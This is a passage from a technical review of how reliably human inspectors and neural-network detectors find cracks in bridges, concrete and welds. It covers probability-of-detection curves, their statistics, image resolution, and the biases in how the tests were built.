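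The closest substitute, *Reliability of Crack Detection for Baseline Condition Assessments* (Laefer, Gannon and Deely, 2010), covers two brick and two concrete buildings in Dublin. Two observers looked for cracks from the pavement, from a lift, in digital photographs and in laser scans. The fullest results are for a four-storey brick building, where the observers reported 95 different cracks across all four methods. Each observer found 13% of these from the pavement. Inspection from the lift found 31%, and photographs examined on a computer revealed up to 46%.

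The observers found more cracks in photographs than from the lift, partly because the lift was too short for a close look at the top of the building. They disagreed about the photographs by as much as 35 percentage points in some parts of the façade. The percentages are uncertain because the 95 cracks are all those that either observer reported. That total could include false alarms, and it leaves out any crack that both observers missed with every method.

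Laefer and colleagues found that cracks were much easier to see in brick than in concrete, so even these low rates may overstate how many cracks inspectors find in concrete. An owner who wants to know whether a detector beats an inspector at finding 0.2 mm cracks in a concrete beam would have to run a new trial.

### People reading images

Many inspectors now look at images on a screen, which makes it easier to study why they miss cracks. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks, with zero to three cracks in each image. Five people viewed the whole set twice, about a week apart, in a new random order each time.

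The study measures a crack by its depth in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), because a deeper crack leaves less metal to absorb the X-rays and so produces more contrast. The statistical model assumes that there is a depth at which a given person just detects a given crack. On average this depth was 33.4 micrometres, and it varied for four reasons:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation, in micrometres |
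|---|---|
| Differences between cracks of the same depth | 14.9 |
| Differences between people | 4.1 |
| Repeat viewings by the same person | 2.1 |
| Particular people having trouble with particular cracks | 0.8 |

The probability that a randomly chosen person finds a randomly chosen crack of depth x is then

PoD(x) = Φ((x − 33.4) / √(14.9² + 4.1² + 2.1² + 0.8²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The square root comes to 15.6, which puts a90 at about 53 micrometres. If all cracks of the same depth were equally easy to see, a90 would be only about 39.

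These figures also suggest why the Purdue curve rises so slowly. According to the model, an average viewer almost always finds a 40-micrometre crack of ordinary difficulty but almost never finds one of the same depth that is one standard deviation harder to see. A PoD of 70% can therefore mean that people find most cracks of that size nearly every time and almost never find the rest.

How hard a crack was to see depended mainly on its contrast and surroundings. Xia and colleagues found that tight cracks were harder to see at any weld thickness, and that a shallow crack obvious in thin metal could disappear in thick metal. The weld's irregular surface also camouflaged cracks, much as pores and formwork marks do on concrete.

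Viewers could easily see cracks even when the contrast was only 0.3 times the noise, because each crack covered several hundred pixels. This fits the earlier formula for lines, which gives 400 pixels at that contrast a combined signal-to-noise ratio of 0.3 × √400, or 6.

Viewers also missed far more cracks in early sessions, when they could adjust how the image's grey levels appeared on the screen, than they did with fixed settings. The researchers discarded those sessions and repeated the test. An owner who has people check a detector's photographs should therefore fix the display settings as well as the camera's resolution.

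The estimate of how much people differ is weak because it rests on five viewers, two of them inexperienced. Its 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 16 micrometres, so the variation between people could be about as large as the variation between cracks. The cracks were simple simulated notches in X-ray images, and their depths don't translate into crack widths in a photograph of a bridge.

Still, if cracks of the same size differ this much, an a90 depends heavily on which cracks the testers chose. A detector with a smaller a90 than the Purdue inspectors may just have been tested on easier cracks, so a fair comparison would test both on the same cracks.

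## Probability-of-detection curves for crack detectors

Engineers can compare a detector with an inspector directly if both have a PoD curve. A team at Eindhoven University of Technology has fitted two such curves for detectors of fatigue cracks in steel bridges. On the newer curve, from August 2026, the detector finds more cracks than the Purdue inspectors at every length up to about 150 mm. The significance of that result depends on how the team fitted the curve and, even more, on where the test cracks came from.

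### Fitting a curve to hits and misses

The fit uses a hit or a miss for each crack of known length. A detector's confidence scores contain more information than hits and misses, but the standard way of using them assumes that they scatter evenly around a straight line. The scores in both Eindhoven studies didn't, so the team applied a decision threshold and kept only the hits and misses.

The model is logistic regression on the logarithm of length. If p is the probability of finding a crack a millimetres long, then

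ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ ln a.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection. Changing β₀ shifts the curve towards shorter or longer cracks, and β₁ sets its steepness. Doubling the crack length multiplies the odds of detection by 2 to the power β₁.

Software chooses β₀ and β₁ to make the observed hits and misses as probable as possible. Suppose a detector finds a 10 mm crack, misses a 25 mm crack and finds a 100 mm crack. With β₀ = −1.890 and β₁ = 0.858, the curve gives detection probabilities of 0.521, 0.705 and 0.887 for these lengths. The likelihood, meaning the probability of this set of results, is 0.521 × (1 − 0.705) × 0.887, or about 0.136. A steeper curve with β₀ = −4 and β₁ = 1.4 has a likelihood of 0.109, so it fits slightly worse.

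For the confidence band, the software keeps every pair for which

−2 ln(likelihood / highest likelihood) ≤ 5.99.

The 95% band is built from every curve that is at least one twentieth as likely as the best one. At each length, the highest and lowest of these curves form the edges of the band, and the lower edge gives a90/95. With only three cracks, the steeper curve and many others stay well inside the band, but testing on more cracks would rule out more curves.

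*Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection Curves* (Annis and Gandossi, 2012) recommends using at least 60 cracks, based on thousands of simulated hit/miss experiments. With fewer, chance occasionally produces a curve on which longer cracks are harder to find, or the software cannot fit a curve.

They also warn that the formula forces the curve down to 0% for tiny cracks and up to 100% for very long ones, whatever the inspection conditions. A crack behind a bracket stays hidden however long it is, so the true curve levels off below 100%. Background noise can keep the curve above 0%, because a method that reports almost anything will seem to find some cracks of every size.

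### The 2023 curve and its false alarms

In *Probability of detection curve for the automatic visual inspection of steel bridges*, Kompanets, Leonetti and colleagues (2023) started from about 16,000 photographs that inspectors had taken with handheld cameras, and trained and validated a segmentation network on 755 of them. For the PoD test they used 100 photographs in which an inspector had marked the crack's length on the steel, and 300 without cracks. Some of the 100 came from the training images, which probably inflates the result. False alarms had a large effect on the team's first PoD curve.

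After ordinary training, the network marked something in almost every photograph because it had learned to label dark lines as cracks. Kompanets and colleagues therefore trained it further on the places it had mislabeled. They used a Tversky loss with a weight of 0.9 on false alarms and 0.1 on misses, the reverse of the weighting that raised recall in the brain scans. This lowered the false-alarm rate on crack-free photographs to 69%.

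The 69% comes from a formula for an upper confidence limit. If the limit was the usual 95% one, the network raised false alarms on about 64% of the 300 photographs. At either rate, an engineer would still have to check most of the photographs of sound steel.

One likely reason is that the network processed only one patch of 512 by 512 pixels at a time, which often isn't enough to tell a crack from a shadow or a joint. Kompanets, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Segmentation of Cracks in High-Resolution Images of Steel Bridges*, cite a supporting test on a similar set of photographs. In that test, a segmentation network used alone had an IoU of 35%. The IoU rose to 63% when another network with a wider view first selected the patches likely to contain a crack.

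Kompanets and colleagues fitted the 2023 curve twice, with two definitions of a hit:

| What counts towards a hit | a50 | a90 | a90/95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels marked anywhere in the photograph | 33 mm | 183 mm | 428 mm |
| Only pixels marked on the crack itself | 79 mm | 428 mm | 1,255 mm |

Under the looser definition, a photograph was a hit if the network marked enough pixels anywhere in it. If the network missed the crack but marked a long shadow, that was a hit too. Let q be the probability that the network finds the crack itself, and f the probability that false marks alone are enough for a hit. If the two are independent, the measured probability of detection is

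q + f(1 − q),

which is higher than q whenever there are false alarms and the network misses some cracks. At 100 mm, the looser curve gives about 81% and the stricter one 58%. False marks therefore turned more than half of the misses at that length into hits.

The looser definition makes sense if the software only sorts photographs and a person then studies every one it flags, since that person may notice a crack the software missed. But a program that flagged 64% of all photographs at random would also flag 64% of those with cracks. For cracks shorter than about 50 mm, the looser curve is below 64%, so this detector flagged photographs with a short crack less often than photographs with none. Kompanets and colleagues note that the crack-free photographs often showed other parts of the bridge, which had more crack-like lines.

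The a90/95 figures are also rough. The value 427.9 mm is published once as an a90/95 and once as an a90, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The 2023 study also used a cut-off of 3.84 instead of 5.99 for its confidence band, so the band includes only curves at least about one seventh as likely as the best one. The wider band used in the 2026 study would have given a longer a90/95.

### The 2026 curve

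For the newer study, Kompanets and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, which looks at the whole photograph and draws boxes around cracks. From 6,163 inspection photographs, they picked 239 in which they could read the crack's length from an inspector's markings, and kept these out of training. A box now had to be on the crack to count as a hit, so a mark elsewhere in the photograph no longer counted.

They set the decision threshold at 0.01, meaning that the network needed to be only 1% confident to report a crack. It then missed about 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the photographs. The fitted curve is

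PoD = 1 / (1 + exp(1.890 − 0.858 ln a)),

which gives an a50 of 9 mm and an a90 of 117 mm. The table compares it with the curve from the Purdue trial and with the DNVGL curve, which comes from a recommended practice for planning inspections.

| Crack length | Detector | Purdue inspectors | DNVGL curve for visual inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 25 mm | 71% | 50% | 41% |
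| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |

The Purdue figures for 10 and 150 mm are extrapolations, because the cracks in that trial were 13 to 137 mm long. The Purdue formula uses crack length instead of its logarithm and gives a 38% chance of finding a crack of zero length, so it can't be trusted far below 13 mm. At 300 mm it gives 99.5%, compared with 95% for the detector, but the Purdue trial had no cracks that long.

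The detector's curve has a similar weakness at the short end. It gives a 13% chance of finding a crack 1 mm long, which is hard to believe when the network has shrunk the photograph to 1,500 pixels. In this kind of fit, the average predicted probability equals the share of hits, here about 90%. Since the curve flattens as length increases, the test cracks must have averaged more than 100 mm. Most of the Purdue cracks were shorter than that. The detector's largest lead over the inspectors is at lengths that may have been rare in its own test.

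The 9 mm a50 is also less impressive than it looks. Annis and Gandossi compare two invented inspections with the same a90 and conclude that the one with the smaller a50 is probably worse. Because its PoD rises slowly with flaw size, that inspection picks up many harmless flaws and still misses too many large ones. The Eindhoven detector's PoD also rises slowly, from 50% for 9 mm cracks to 89% for 100 mm cracks.

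Two scoring choices probably improved the detector's results. Kompanets and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at its effect on the same 239 photographs, so the detector could do somewhat worse on new photographs at that threshold. They also matched boxes leniently, counting a predicted box as a hit if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.2, if it covered at least 80% of the true box, or if at least 80% of it lay inside the true box. This rule was meant to avoid penalizing small errors around thin cracks, and a box on part of a long crack would bring an engineer to the right place, but a box around the entire photograph would also count as a hit.

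The false-alarm rate is harder to interpret than in the 2023 study, because all 239 photographs contain a crack. The 2023 study cited and followed a rule of thumb that calls for three specimens without flaws for every one with a flaw. The *Cracks in Steel Bridges (CSB) dataset* (Kompanets, Leonetti and colleagues, 2024) has a separate folder of crack-free test photographs that could be used for a similar check. If the 20% rate also held for crack-free photographs, inspectors surveying 5,000 photographs, nearly all of sound steel, would have to check about 1,000 of them unnecessarily.

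### How much crack goes undetected

A detector that is better on short cracks and worse on long ones could be better or worse overall, depending on how long a bridge's cracks are. Kompanets and colleagues compared the three curves by simulation. They drew crack lengths at random from a chosen distribution and used each curve to decide whether an inspection found the crack, until each method had missed at least a million. They then divided the total length of missed cracks by the total length of all cracks.

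When cracks averaged 37 mm, with a standard deviation equal to the average, the detector missed 20% of the total crack length. The missed share was 34% under the Purdue curve and 43% under the DNVGL curve. When cracks averaged 372 mm, the detector missed 4%, compared with 2% under the Purdue curve and 9% under the DNVGL curve.

The same undetected share can come from many short cracks or a few long ones, and the long ones are usually more dangerous. Kompanets and colleagues therefore also measured how far each inspection shifted the distribution of remaining cracks towards shorter lengths. By that measure, the Purdue inspectors did far better than the detector on the longest set of cracks.

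The simulation turns the three curves into figures an owner can use but adds no evidence about whether the curves are right. In particular, the Purdue results for cracks averaging 372 mm are almost entirely extrapolated.

### Resolution and distance

Kompanets and colleagues then added the resolution r, in pixels per millimetre, to the model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.446 + 0.881 ln a + 1.058 ln r.

This gives a surface instead of a curve, with a probability for every combination of length and resolution. For a 25 mm crack at 3 pixels per millimetre, the three terms are −3.446, 2.836 and 1.162. They add up to 0.552, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.552)), or 0.63.

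The table also shows how far away a camera could be if its pixels each cover 0.000125 radians. The last column comes from a simpler method, in which the team sorted the photographs into four resolution bands and fitted a separate curve to each.

| Pixels per millimetre | Distance | 25 mm crack | 100 mm crack | 25 mm crack, separate curve for the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 m | 21% | 47% | 36% (band 0–1) |
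| 1.5 | 5.3 m | 45% | 74% | 60% (band 1–2) |
| 3 | 2.7 m | 63% | 85% | 67% (band 2–4) |
| 17 | 0.47 m | 92% | 97% | 69% (band 4–30) |

The paper gives this camera's resolution at 7 m as 1.5 pixels per millimetre, but by its own formula the camera reaches that resolution at 5.3 m. At 7 m the resolution is only 1.14 pixels per millimetre, and the chance of finding a 25 mm crack falls from 45% to 38%. An owner who planned drone flights from the 7 m figure would miss more cracks than expected.

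The multipliers of ln a and ln r are nearly equal, so detection depends roughly on a × r, which is the crack's length in pixels. A crack 150 pixels long has a 78% chance of detection if it is 25 mm long at 6 pixels/mm, 76% if it is 50 mm long at 3 pixels/mm, and 72% if it is 150 mm long at 1 pixel/mm. The 2023 study suggested plotting PoD against length in pixels for this reason. Such a plot would help an owner choose a camera and its distance from the structure together.

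Resolution clearly matters, since adding it to the model improved the fit by 69.66 on a scale where anything above 3.84 is statistically significant. The size of its effect is less certain because the two methods in the table disagree at both ends. For a 25 mm crack, the separate curve for the band from 4 to 30 pixels per millimetre gives 69%, which the surface gives at just under 4 pixels per millimetre. Perhaps most of the photographs in that band were close to its lower end, in which case the 92% at 17 pixels per millimetre rests on little data. A drone would also have trouble getting close enough for that resolution. Kompanets and colleagues noted in 2023 that drones can't always safely come within 1 m of a bridge. At 1 m, the surface gives 83%.

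The way the team filled the four bands may explain some of the disagreement. They had too few photographs for four curves, so they added two smaller copies of each one, shrunk by factors of 2 and 4. But the network shrinks both a photograph 4,608 pixels wide and its half-size copy to 1,500 pixels. The two then look almost the same, even though the copy counts as having half the resolution. This would make resolution seem less important than it is. The three versions of a photograph are also not independent trials, so if the team fitted the surface to the copies as well, the figure of 69.66 overstates the evidence.

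The resizing also limits what an owner can gain from a better camera. Doubling the sensor's pixel count while keeping the same view doubles r in the formula, but this network would still receive 1,500 pixels. Moving closer or using a longer lens does help. So would splitting the image into tiles or shrinking it with the crack-preserving method that Kompanets and colleagues had developed earlier.

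Software that sharpens photographs may not help. In another experiment that Kompanets, Pai and colleagues describe, researchers used a neural network to increase the resolution of steel-bridge photographs before training a crack detector on them. The detector got worse, possibly because the network had added realistic detail that wasn't on the steel.

### Does the detector beat the inspectors?

On paper, the detector finds more cracks than the Purdue inspectors, for cracks up to about 150 mm in photographs like those in the test. The detection curve that leaves out resolution matches the surface that includes it at about 4 pixels per millimetre, which the example camera reaches from 2 m. From 5.3 m, the same detector would find fewer 25 mm cracks than the inspectors.

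Kompanets and colleagues go further in their conclusions, stating that the detector is better over the entire range of crack lengths if each pixel covers less than 0.0001 radians and the camera is less than 3 m away. At those limits, the resolution is 3.3 pixels per millimetre, and the detector's curve stays above the Purdue curve only up to about 137 mm, which is also the length of the longest crack at Purdue. The claim therefore holds within the range of the inspectors' data, but the team's own simulation contradicts it for longer cracks. At 3 pixels per millimetre and an average crack length of 372 mm, the detector left about 5% of the crack length undetected, compared with 0.3% to 2.4% under the Purdue curve.

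A more basic problem is that a person had already found, measured and marked all 239 cracks in the test, so human inspectors would score 100% by construction. The set therefore can't show that a detector finds cracks that inspectors miss.

A test collection made up of cracks that inspectors found also favours cracks that are easy to see. Suppose half of the 25 mm cracks on a bridge are easy and half are hard, and that inspectors and a detector each find 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Both find 65% overall. But 69% of the cracks that the inspectors found are easy, so the detector scores 75% when tested on those cracks alone. It appears to be 10 points better than the inspectors, although the two are equally good. These numbers are invented, but a bias of that size would account for all of the detector's 8-point lead at 100 mm and about half of its 21-point lead at 25 mm. Cracks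 like the three that all 30 Purdue inspectors missed, one of them 83 mm long, would rarely get into such a collection.

The inspectors' marks may also help the detector. The 2023 study used a segmentation network, which works from small patches, partly because most of its crack photographs contain marks that a network with a view of the whole photograph could learn to look for. Faster R-CNN has such a view, and every photograph in the 2026 test has a length marked on the steel. In some photographs in the collection, the inspector had also removed the paint at the crack's tips.

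The effect could also go the other way. Kompanets, Pai and colleagues point out that networks easily mistake handwriting for cracks, so one group trained its network to recognise handwriting as a separate category. A simple experiment would be to erase the marks with image-editing software, rerun the detector, and then paste the same marks onto photographs of sound steel. Until someone does this, nobody can tell how much of the 2026 curve comes from the marks.

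People had also framed the photographs. An inspector who has found a crack walks up to it, points the camera at it and checks that the picture is sharp. At Purdue, the inspectors had to search for the cracks first. An automated inspection has to both capture a crack and detect it, so its overall PoD is the probability that some photograph shows the crack well enough, multiplied by the detector's PoD for that photograph. For 25 mm cracks, the automated inspection loses its lead over the Purdue inspectors if the camera adequately captures fewer than about 70% of the cracks. For 100 mm cracks, the threshold is about 91%.

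Some differences between the tests put the detector at a disadvantage. Its photographs came from bridges in use, with dirt, oil stains and insects on the steel and varied lighting. The Purdue specimens were cleaner, about a quarter of their cracks were artificial cuts, and the inspectors knew that they were looking for cracks. Because the two curves come from such different material, a 10-point gap in either direction is weak evidence that one performs better than the other. The 2026 study still provides good evidence that the detector can find most of the cracks that inspectors have photographed from close up. That would be useful for sorting a photo archive, and it is a reasonable basis for trying the detector alongside inspectors, as Kompanets and colleagues recommend.

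A fairer comparison requires testers to choose the cracks before anyone looks for them. Xia and colleagues did this for the simulated X-ray images. They estimated the size of the smallest crack a person could see and centred the range of crack sizes on it, and the simulator recorded the position of every crack, including those nobody found. For steel, testers could grow cracks in specimens, leave the cracks unmarked and photograph all the specimens from a fixed path.

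### What the DNVGL curve rests on

The detector's lead over the DNVGL curve is larger and extends to long cracks, but the curve may not be based on measurements. In 2023, Kompanets and colleagues wrote that it rests solely on expert judgment, with no experimental data. In 2026, they wrote that it was based on both data and expert opinion, and called it the accepted standard in the field. Both papers cite the same recommended practice, and neither explains the change.

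Another reason for caution is that the DNV document is for offshore structures, where access, lighting and coatings can be quite different from those on a road bridge. The current edition, *Probabilistic methods for planning of inspection for fatigue cracks in offshore structures* (2019, amended October 2025), covers steel frames standing on the seabed, floating platforms and production ships. The 2023 comparison used the version of the curve for moderately difficult access, while the Purdue inspectors worked within arm's length.

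If the curve for human inspectors is based mostly on judgment, a detector that outperforms it has only done better than a planning assumption. That result has some value to an owner whose inspection plan uses the curve, but it isn't evidence that the detector finds more cracks than a person does.

### Crack width in concrete

Both Eindhoven curves measure cracks by length. For concrete, the closest equivalent by width comes from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, where Avendaño, Leander and Karoumi (2024), in *Image-Based Concrete Crack Detection Method Using the Median Absolute Deviation*, tested a program without a neural network. It cuts a photograph into tiles of 224 by 224 pixels and finds the median brightness of each tile. It then marks every pixel that is darker than

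median − k × MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a pixel's brightness from the median. A small k marks faint cracks but also more of the background.

The researchers photographed 29 cracks in a column, walls, abutments and an arch, with a camera on a tripod about 1 m away. Each pixel covered 0.1 mm. They measured the cracks at 409 points with a magnifier, finding widths from 0.1 to 1.5 mm, and counted a hit at each point where the program had marked the crack. The program detected 64% to 97% of the points where the crack was 0.1 mm wide, depending on the setting k. Even at the strictest setting, a90 (the width detected with 90% probability) was 0.19 mm.

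These very good figures show that a camera can record a 0.1 mm crack under favourable conditions. A crack of that width fills a whole pixel at this resolution, and the tripod prevented motion blur. This fits the CT experiment, in which cracks one voxel wide were not especially hard to find.

But the figures don't give the probability of finding an unknown crack, because people had located every crack before the test, as in the Eindhoven studies. The 409 points lie on only 29 cracks, and points on the same crack share the same concrete and lighting, so they provide much less information than 409 separate cracks would. The study gives no confidence band. It also misreads a90 by describing 0.19 mm as the largest width that the program could miss, when the program still misses one point in ten at that width.

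In a comparison with two older methods, the new program's lowest accuracy was 97%, which means up to about 1,500 wrong pixels per tile. A few of the hits could be background marks that happened to fall on a measured point, although chance is unlikely to explain most of them. The settings that found the most 0.1 mm points also made the cracks look more than twice their actual width. On a prestressed beam in Wisconsin, that error would move a 0.1 mm crack from the bottom of the "moderate" class to its upper end or into "wide".

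Avendaño's doctoral thesis, *Detection and quantification of cracks in concrete bridges using drone-image inspection* (2024), combined drones, image analysis and neural networks and aimed at the same 0.1 mm width. It reports a high probability of detecting small cracks and shows that inspecting the inside of a box girder this way is feasible, even though conditions there are less than ideal.

There still seems to be no PoD curve by crack width for a neural network on concrete that includes previously unknown cracks and comes with a false-alarm rate on sound surfaces. There is no curve by width for human inspectors either, so nobody can yet say whether a detector or an inspector is more likely to find a 0.2 mm crack in a concrete beam.

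## Field trials on bridges, roads, tunnels and buildings

In a field trial, someone has to get a camera to a real structure, photograph its surface and look for cracks in places nobody has marked. It is harder to establish which cracks are really there. The Purdue researchers knew every crack because they had made them all, but on a bridge in service, the list of true cracks comes from an inspector or from someone studying the same photographs, and either can miss some.

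### Two concrete bridges photographed from close up

Wójcik and Żarski (2020), in *Asesment of State-of-the-Art Methods for Bridge Inspection*, studied a heavily cracked pier under a prestressed concrete bridge. One person took 969 photographs from 20–30 cm away, which took an hour and 40 minutes for about 11 m² of concrete. Each pixel in the combined image covered 0.1 mm, and most of the cracks were narrower than 0.2 mm. A person marked the cracks on a screen, and the researchers then ran DeepCrack, a network published with the dataset of the same name, on the same image.

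Measured by pixel, the network was 97.5% accurate, but its recall was 6.8% and its precision 2.8%. A program that marked nothing would have been 99.3% accurate. Wójcik and Żarski had to lower the decision threshold to 6% to get any detections. The network then marked pores and nearly every other irregularity in the concrete, and still missed most of the thin cracks. It marked 1.8% of all pixels, and marking that many at random would have given a recall of 1.8%.

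The 6.8% recall is a share of crack pixels, not of cracks, and it may understate performance. The hand-marked cracks cover 0.74% of the pixels, which would take about 37 m of crack per square metre if every crack were 0.2 mm wide. Either the pier had a very dense network of cracks or the person drew the lines thicker than the cracks, in which case even a perfect tracing would have lost recall. Thick lines can't explain the poor precision, though, because they make it easier for a detected pixel to fall on a marked crack.

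A mismatch in scale probably explains much of the failure. Cracks in the DeepCrack dataset are about 10 pixels wide on average, while those on the pier were mostly under 2 pixels. A pore 1 mm across is 10 pixels wide at this resolution, so it is closer in width to the training cracks than the pier's cracks are. The camera was adequate, since a person could see the cracks in the same images. The network dates from 2019, and a current one trained on close-ups should do better. Żarski and Wójcik themselves worked on this problem in *KrakN* (Żarski, Wójcik and Miszczak, 2020), a framework for adapting existing networks to thin cracks.

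*Semi-Automatic 3D Crack Map Generation and Width Evaluation for Structural Monitoring* (Merkle, Solass and colleagues, 2023) reports better results on a 40-year-old road bridge near Freiburg, Germany, despite its dirt, graffiti and vegetation. The researchers photographed the underside with a phone and trained a network on 76 photographs. On 25 others, in which they had outlined the cracks by hand, the network's recall was 60% and its precision 56%. All the photographs came from the one bridge, so the training and test images showed similar concrete, and the result is weak evidence of how well the network would do elsewhere.

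Merkle and colleagues also accompanied the official inspection in October 2020. The inspectors measured cracks with a crack scale card, which has printed lines of known width, providing an independent check on crack width. The researchers photographed one crack, which the inspectors had recorded as 0.2 mm wide, from ten distances between 10 and 100 cm. From 10 cm, the network marked only part of the crack but nothing else. From 20 cm, where the crack was about 3 pixels wide, it marked most of the crack. From further away, it missed more of the crack and marked more of the other lines nearby.

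The partial miss at 10 cm shows that a closer photograph isn't always better. Merkle and colleagues suggest that the network had seen too few photographs from that distance, which fits the mismatch Xu and colleagues measured with blurred photographs. Merkle and colleagues also give a rule of thumb from experience that a crack stays detectable, though not measurable, until one pixel covers three times its width, or 0.6 mm per pixel for a 0.2 mm crack. Their furthest photograph was at 0.33 mm per pixel, so this test doesn't support the rule at 0.6 mm.

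The study compared measured widths with the inspectors' figures on only three cracks. The widths largely agreed, but only after a second program trimmed the network's masks, which were too wide. Most local measurements fell close to a whole number of pixels. With 0.1 mm pixels, a 0.2 mm crack and a 0.3 mm crack differ by one pixel.

In another experiment, Merkle and colleagues trained the network on one artificial image of simple shapes and tested it on that same image. Even so, it missed a straight line one pixel wide and marked only 2 of the 39 pixels in a thin, crack-like shape. They conclude that the network's design requires a minimum number of pixels. But the CT network in the earlier experiment used a similar design and found cracks one voxel wide. Another possible cause is the training loss, because the largest shapes had over 160,000 pixels and missing 39 would have barely increased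 the loss.

Neither trial shows how well a detector finds unknown cracks across a whole bridge. At Freiburg, the researchers took their 30 cm close-ups where they already knew of cracks. The bridge's underside measures roughly 8.8 by 26.5 m, and covering it at 0.1 mm per pixel would take about 2,500 of their phone photographs with no overlap. At the pace of the Polish trial, this would take one person about 35 hours.

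### Drone trials in Korea and the United States

A drone can speed up the photography. *A Comparative Study of Bridge Inspection and Condition Assessment* (2022) describes a trial on a 2 km bridge in Gangwon province, South Korea. Two experts inspected the bridge from a ladder truck, while a drone photographed the same surfaces from 2–3 m away and two neural networks searched the photographs. The trial aimed to measure cracks of about 0.3 mm.

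On one concrete pier, the drone system reported all the damage the inspectors had found, plus one more crack and three patches of efflorescence (pale mineral deposits that water leaves on concrete). The area of surface damage counts towards a pier's condition grade, so finding such deposits changed the grades of some piers.

One extra crack is weak evidence that the drone is better. Nobody examined the pier by a third, more reliable method, so a crack that both missed would not appear in the results. Inspection experts confirmed the extra deposits, but the paper does not describe a similar check on the extra crack, which could in principle be a false alarm. On the steel span, neither method found a crack, but the inspectors noted a deformed member that the drone system didn't report because the researchers had not trained it to recognise deformation.

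The trial's best idea was to check the photographs. Before leaving the site, the crew used the drone's position and camera angle to work out which part of the pier each picture showed, and a program looked for gaps in coverage. They tested this on 270 photographs of one face of the pier. Another program scored pictures for blur. These checks address cracks that the camera fails to capture properly, which the Eindhoven tests left out.

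Without such a check, software can fail to build a 3D model from drone photographs. For the Bridge Engineering Center's *Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (2025), written for the Iowa Department of Transportation, researchers flew drones around a bridge and tried three modelling programs. All three failed on the substructure, where the pilots had flown by hand and the pictures did not overlap regularly.

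The Iowa detector was YOLOv7, a fast network that draws boxes around objects, with additions for measuring cracks. Its training set had 7,165 images of cracks, some from the internet. The report gives a true-positive rate of 88% for cracks in the project's own images. The narrowest crack with a stated width was 0.56 mm, and the software's measurement was off by about 9%, or 0.05 mm.

The report concludes that the system significantly improves on traditional inspection. The results don't support that, because they don't compare the system with an inspector searching the same surfaces or count missed cracks by size. Most of the results are single photographs in which the detector succeeded. A 0.56 mm crack is also well above the 0.3 mm at which Wisconsin's "moderate" class begins for ordinary reinforced concrete. *Development of UAS-enabled Bridge Deck Inspection System from Investigation to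 Implementation* (Almasi, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a drone test in New Mexico on two cracks of similar size, 0.51 and 1.53 mm wide.

| Trial | Who decided which cracks were real | Number of cracks | Narrowest crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wójcik and Żarski | A person marking the same images on a screen | Not given | Under 0.2 mm |
| Merkle and colleagues | Official inspectors for width; the researchers for recall | 3 compared for width, 1 photographed at ten distances | 0.2 mm |
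| South Korean drone trial | The two inspectors in the comparison | Not given; 1 reported only by the drone system | About 0.3 mm (target) |
| Bridge Engineering Center | People drawing boxes on images; measurements for single cracks | 2 measured examples | 0.56 mm |

Such small numbers can't establish a detection rate.

### Roads, tunnels and buildings

These trials all took place on bridges, and the results may not apply to other structures. A survey vehicle photographs a road at speed, and wet patches, tyre marks and sealed cracks all look like damage. OpenCrack's low scores on wide road scenes suggest that distance and clutter are serious problems there, but they don't measure how often cracks of a given width are missed. To measure that, a road agency would have to close a lane, measure the cracks by hand and then drive the survey vehicle over them at normal speed, preferably several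 times and in different light.

Tunnel linings have joints between their segments, and lamps cause glare. KeAi Publishing's *Advancing Tunnel Crack Detection with AI for Safer Infrastructure Inspection and Monitoring* describes a network from October 2026 designed to miss fewer cracks under these conditions. Its developers used 10,422 images, some from metro tunnels in Ningbo and Shanghai and the rest from public crack datasets. The network had better recall than the older networks they compared it with. The announcement gives no results by crack width, and an average over this mixed collection doesn't show how the network did in the metro tunnels alone.

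For buildings, researchers could add a detector to a survey like the one Laefer and colleagues made in Dublin. They would also need to inspect every part of the wall closely to find cracks that all the other methods had missed.

### Inspectors working with software

Most owners are likely to use a detector to help inspectors, so the miss rate that matters is that of the inspector and the software together. *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested this pairing with six people. Each drove a small robot around an arena for three minutes and counted cracks on its video feed, once alone and once with a detector drawing boxes around suspected cracks. On average, they found 60% of the cracks alone and 90% with the detector.

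All six people did better with the software. If the boxes had made no difference, that would happen by chance only once in 64 such experiments, so the software probably helped. How much it helped is much less certain. The "concrete" consisted of printed pictures on barriers, and Kim and colleagues don't give the widths of the cracks. The participants also reported only a total at the end of each run, so a false alarm could have offset a missed crack. The researchers call the experiment a pilot and draw no conclusions about safety from it.

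It also leaves open whether people search less carefully once software has marked an image. Suppose the software marks a share *s* of the cracks, the person accepts all of these, and the person then finds a share *u* of the cracks that the software missed. Together they find

s + (1 − s)u.

The total would be 90% if the software marked 75% of the cracks and the participants found 60% of the rest, as they did when working alone, or if the software marked 90% and the participants stopped searching. The detector's validation score of 81.6% isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because it combines precision and recall and comes from other images.

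The participants rated the mental demand of the task at 7.8 out of 10 without the software and 3.2 with it. The lower rating could mean that they had more attention left for difficult cracks, or that they had stopped searching. Their frustration hardly changed, partly because false alarms distracted them.

Whether software helps find small cracks depends on how carefully inspectors still search the concrete it leaves unmarked. In an invented example, an inspector working alone finds 50% of hairline cracks and a detector marks 20%. If the inspector searches the unmarked concrete as carefully as before, and the two miss cracks independently, together they find 60%. If the inspector finds only 25% of the unmarked cracks, the total drops to 40%, which is worse than having no software. To break even, the inspector has to find 37.5% of the unmarked cracks. If the detector marks 95% of wide cracks,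 less careful searching would barely change the total for those, so the average across all cracks could improve while hairline detection got worse.

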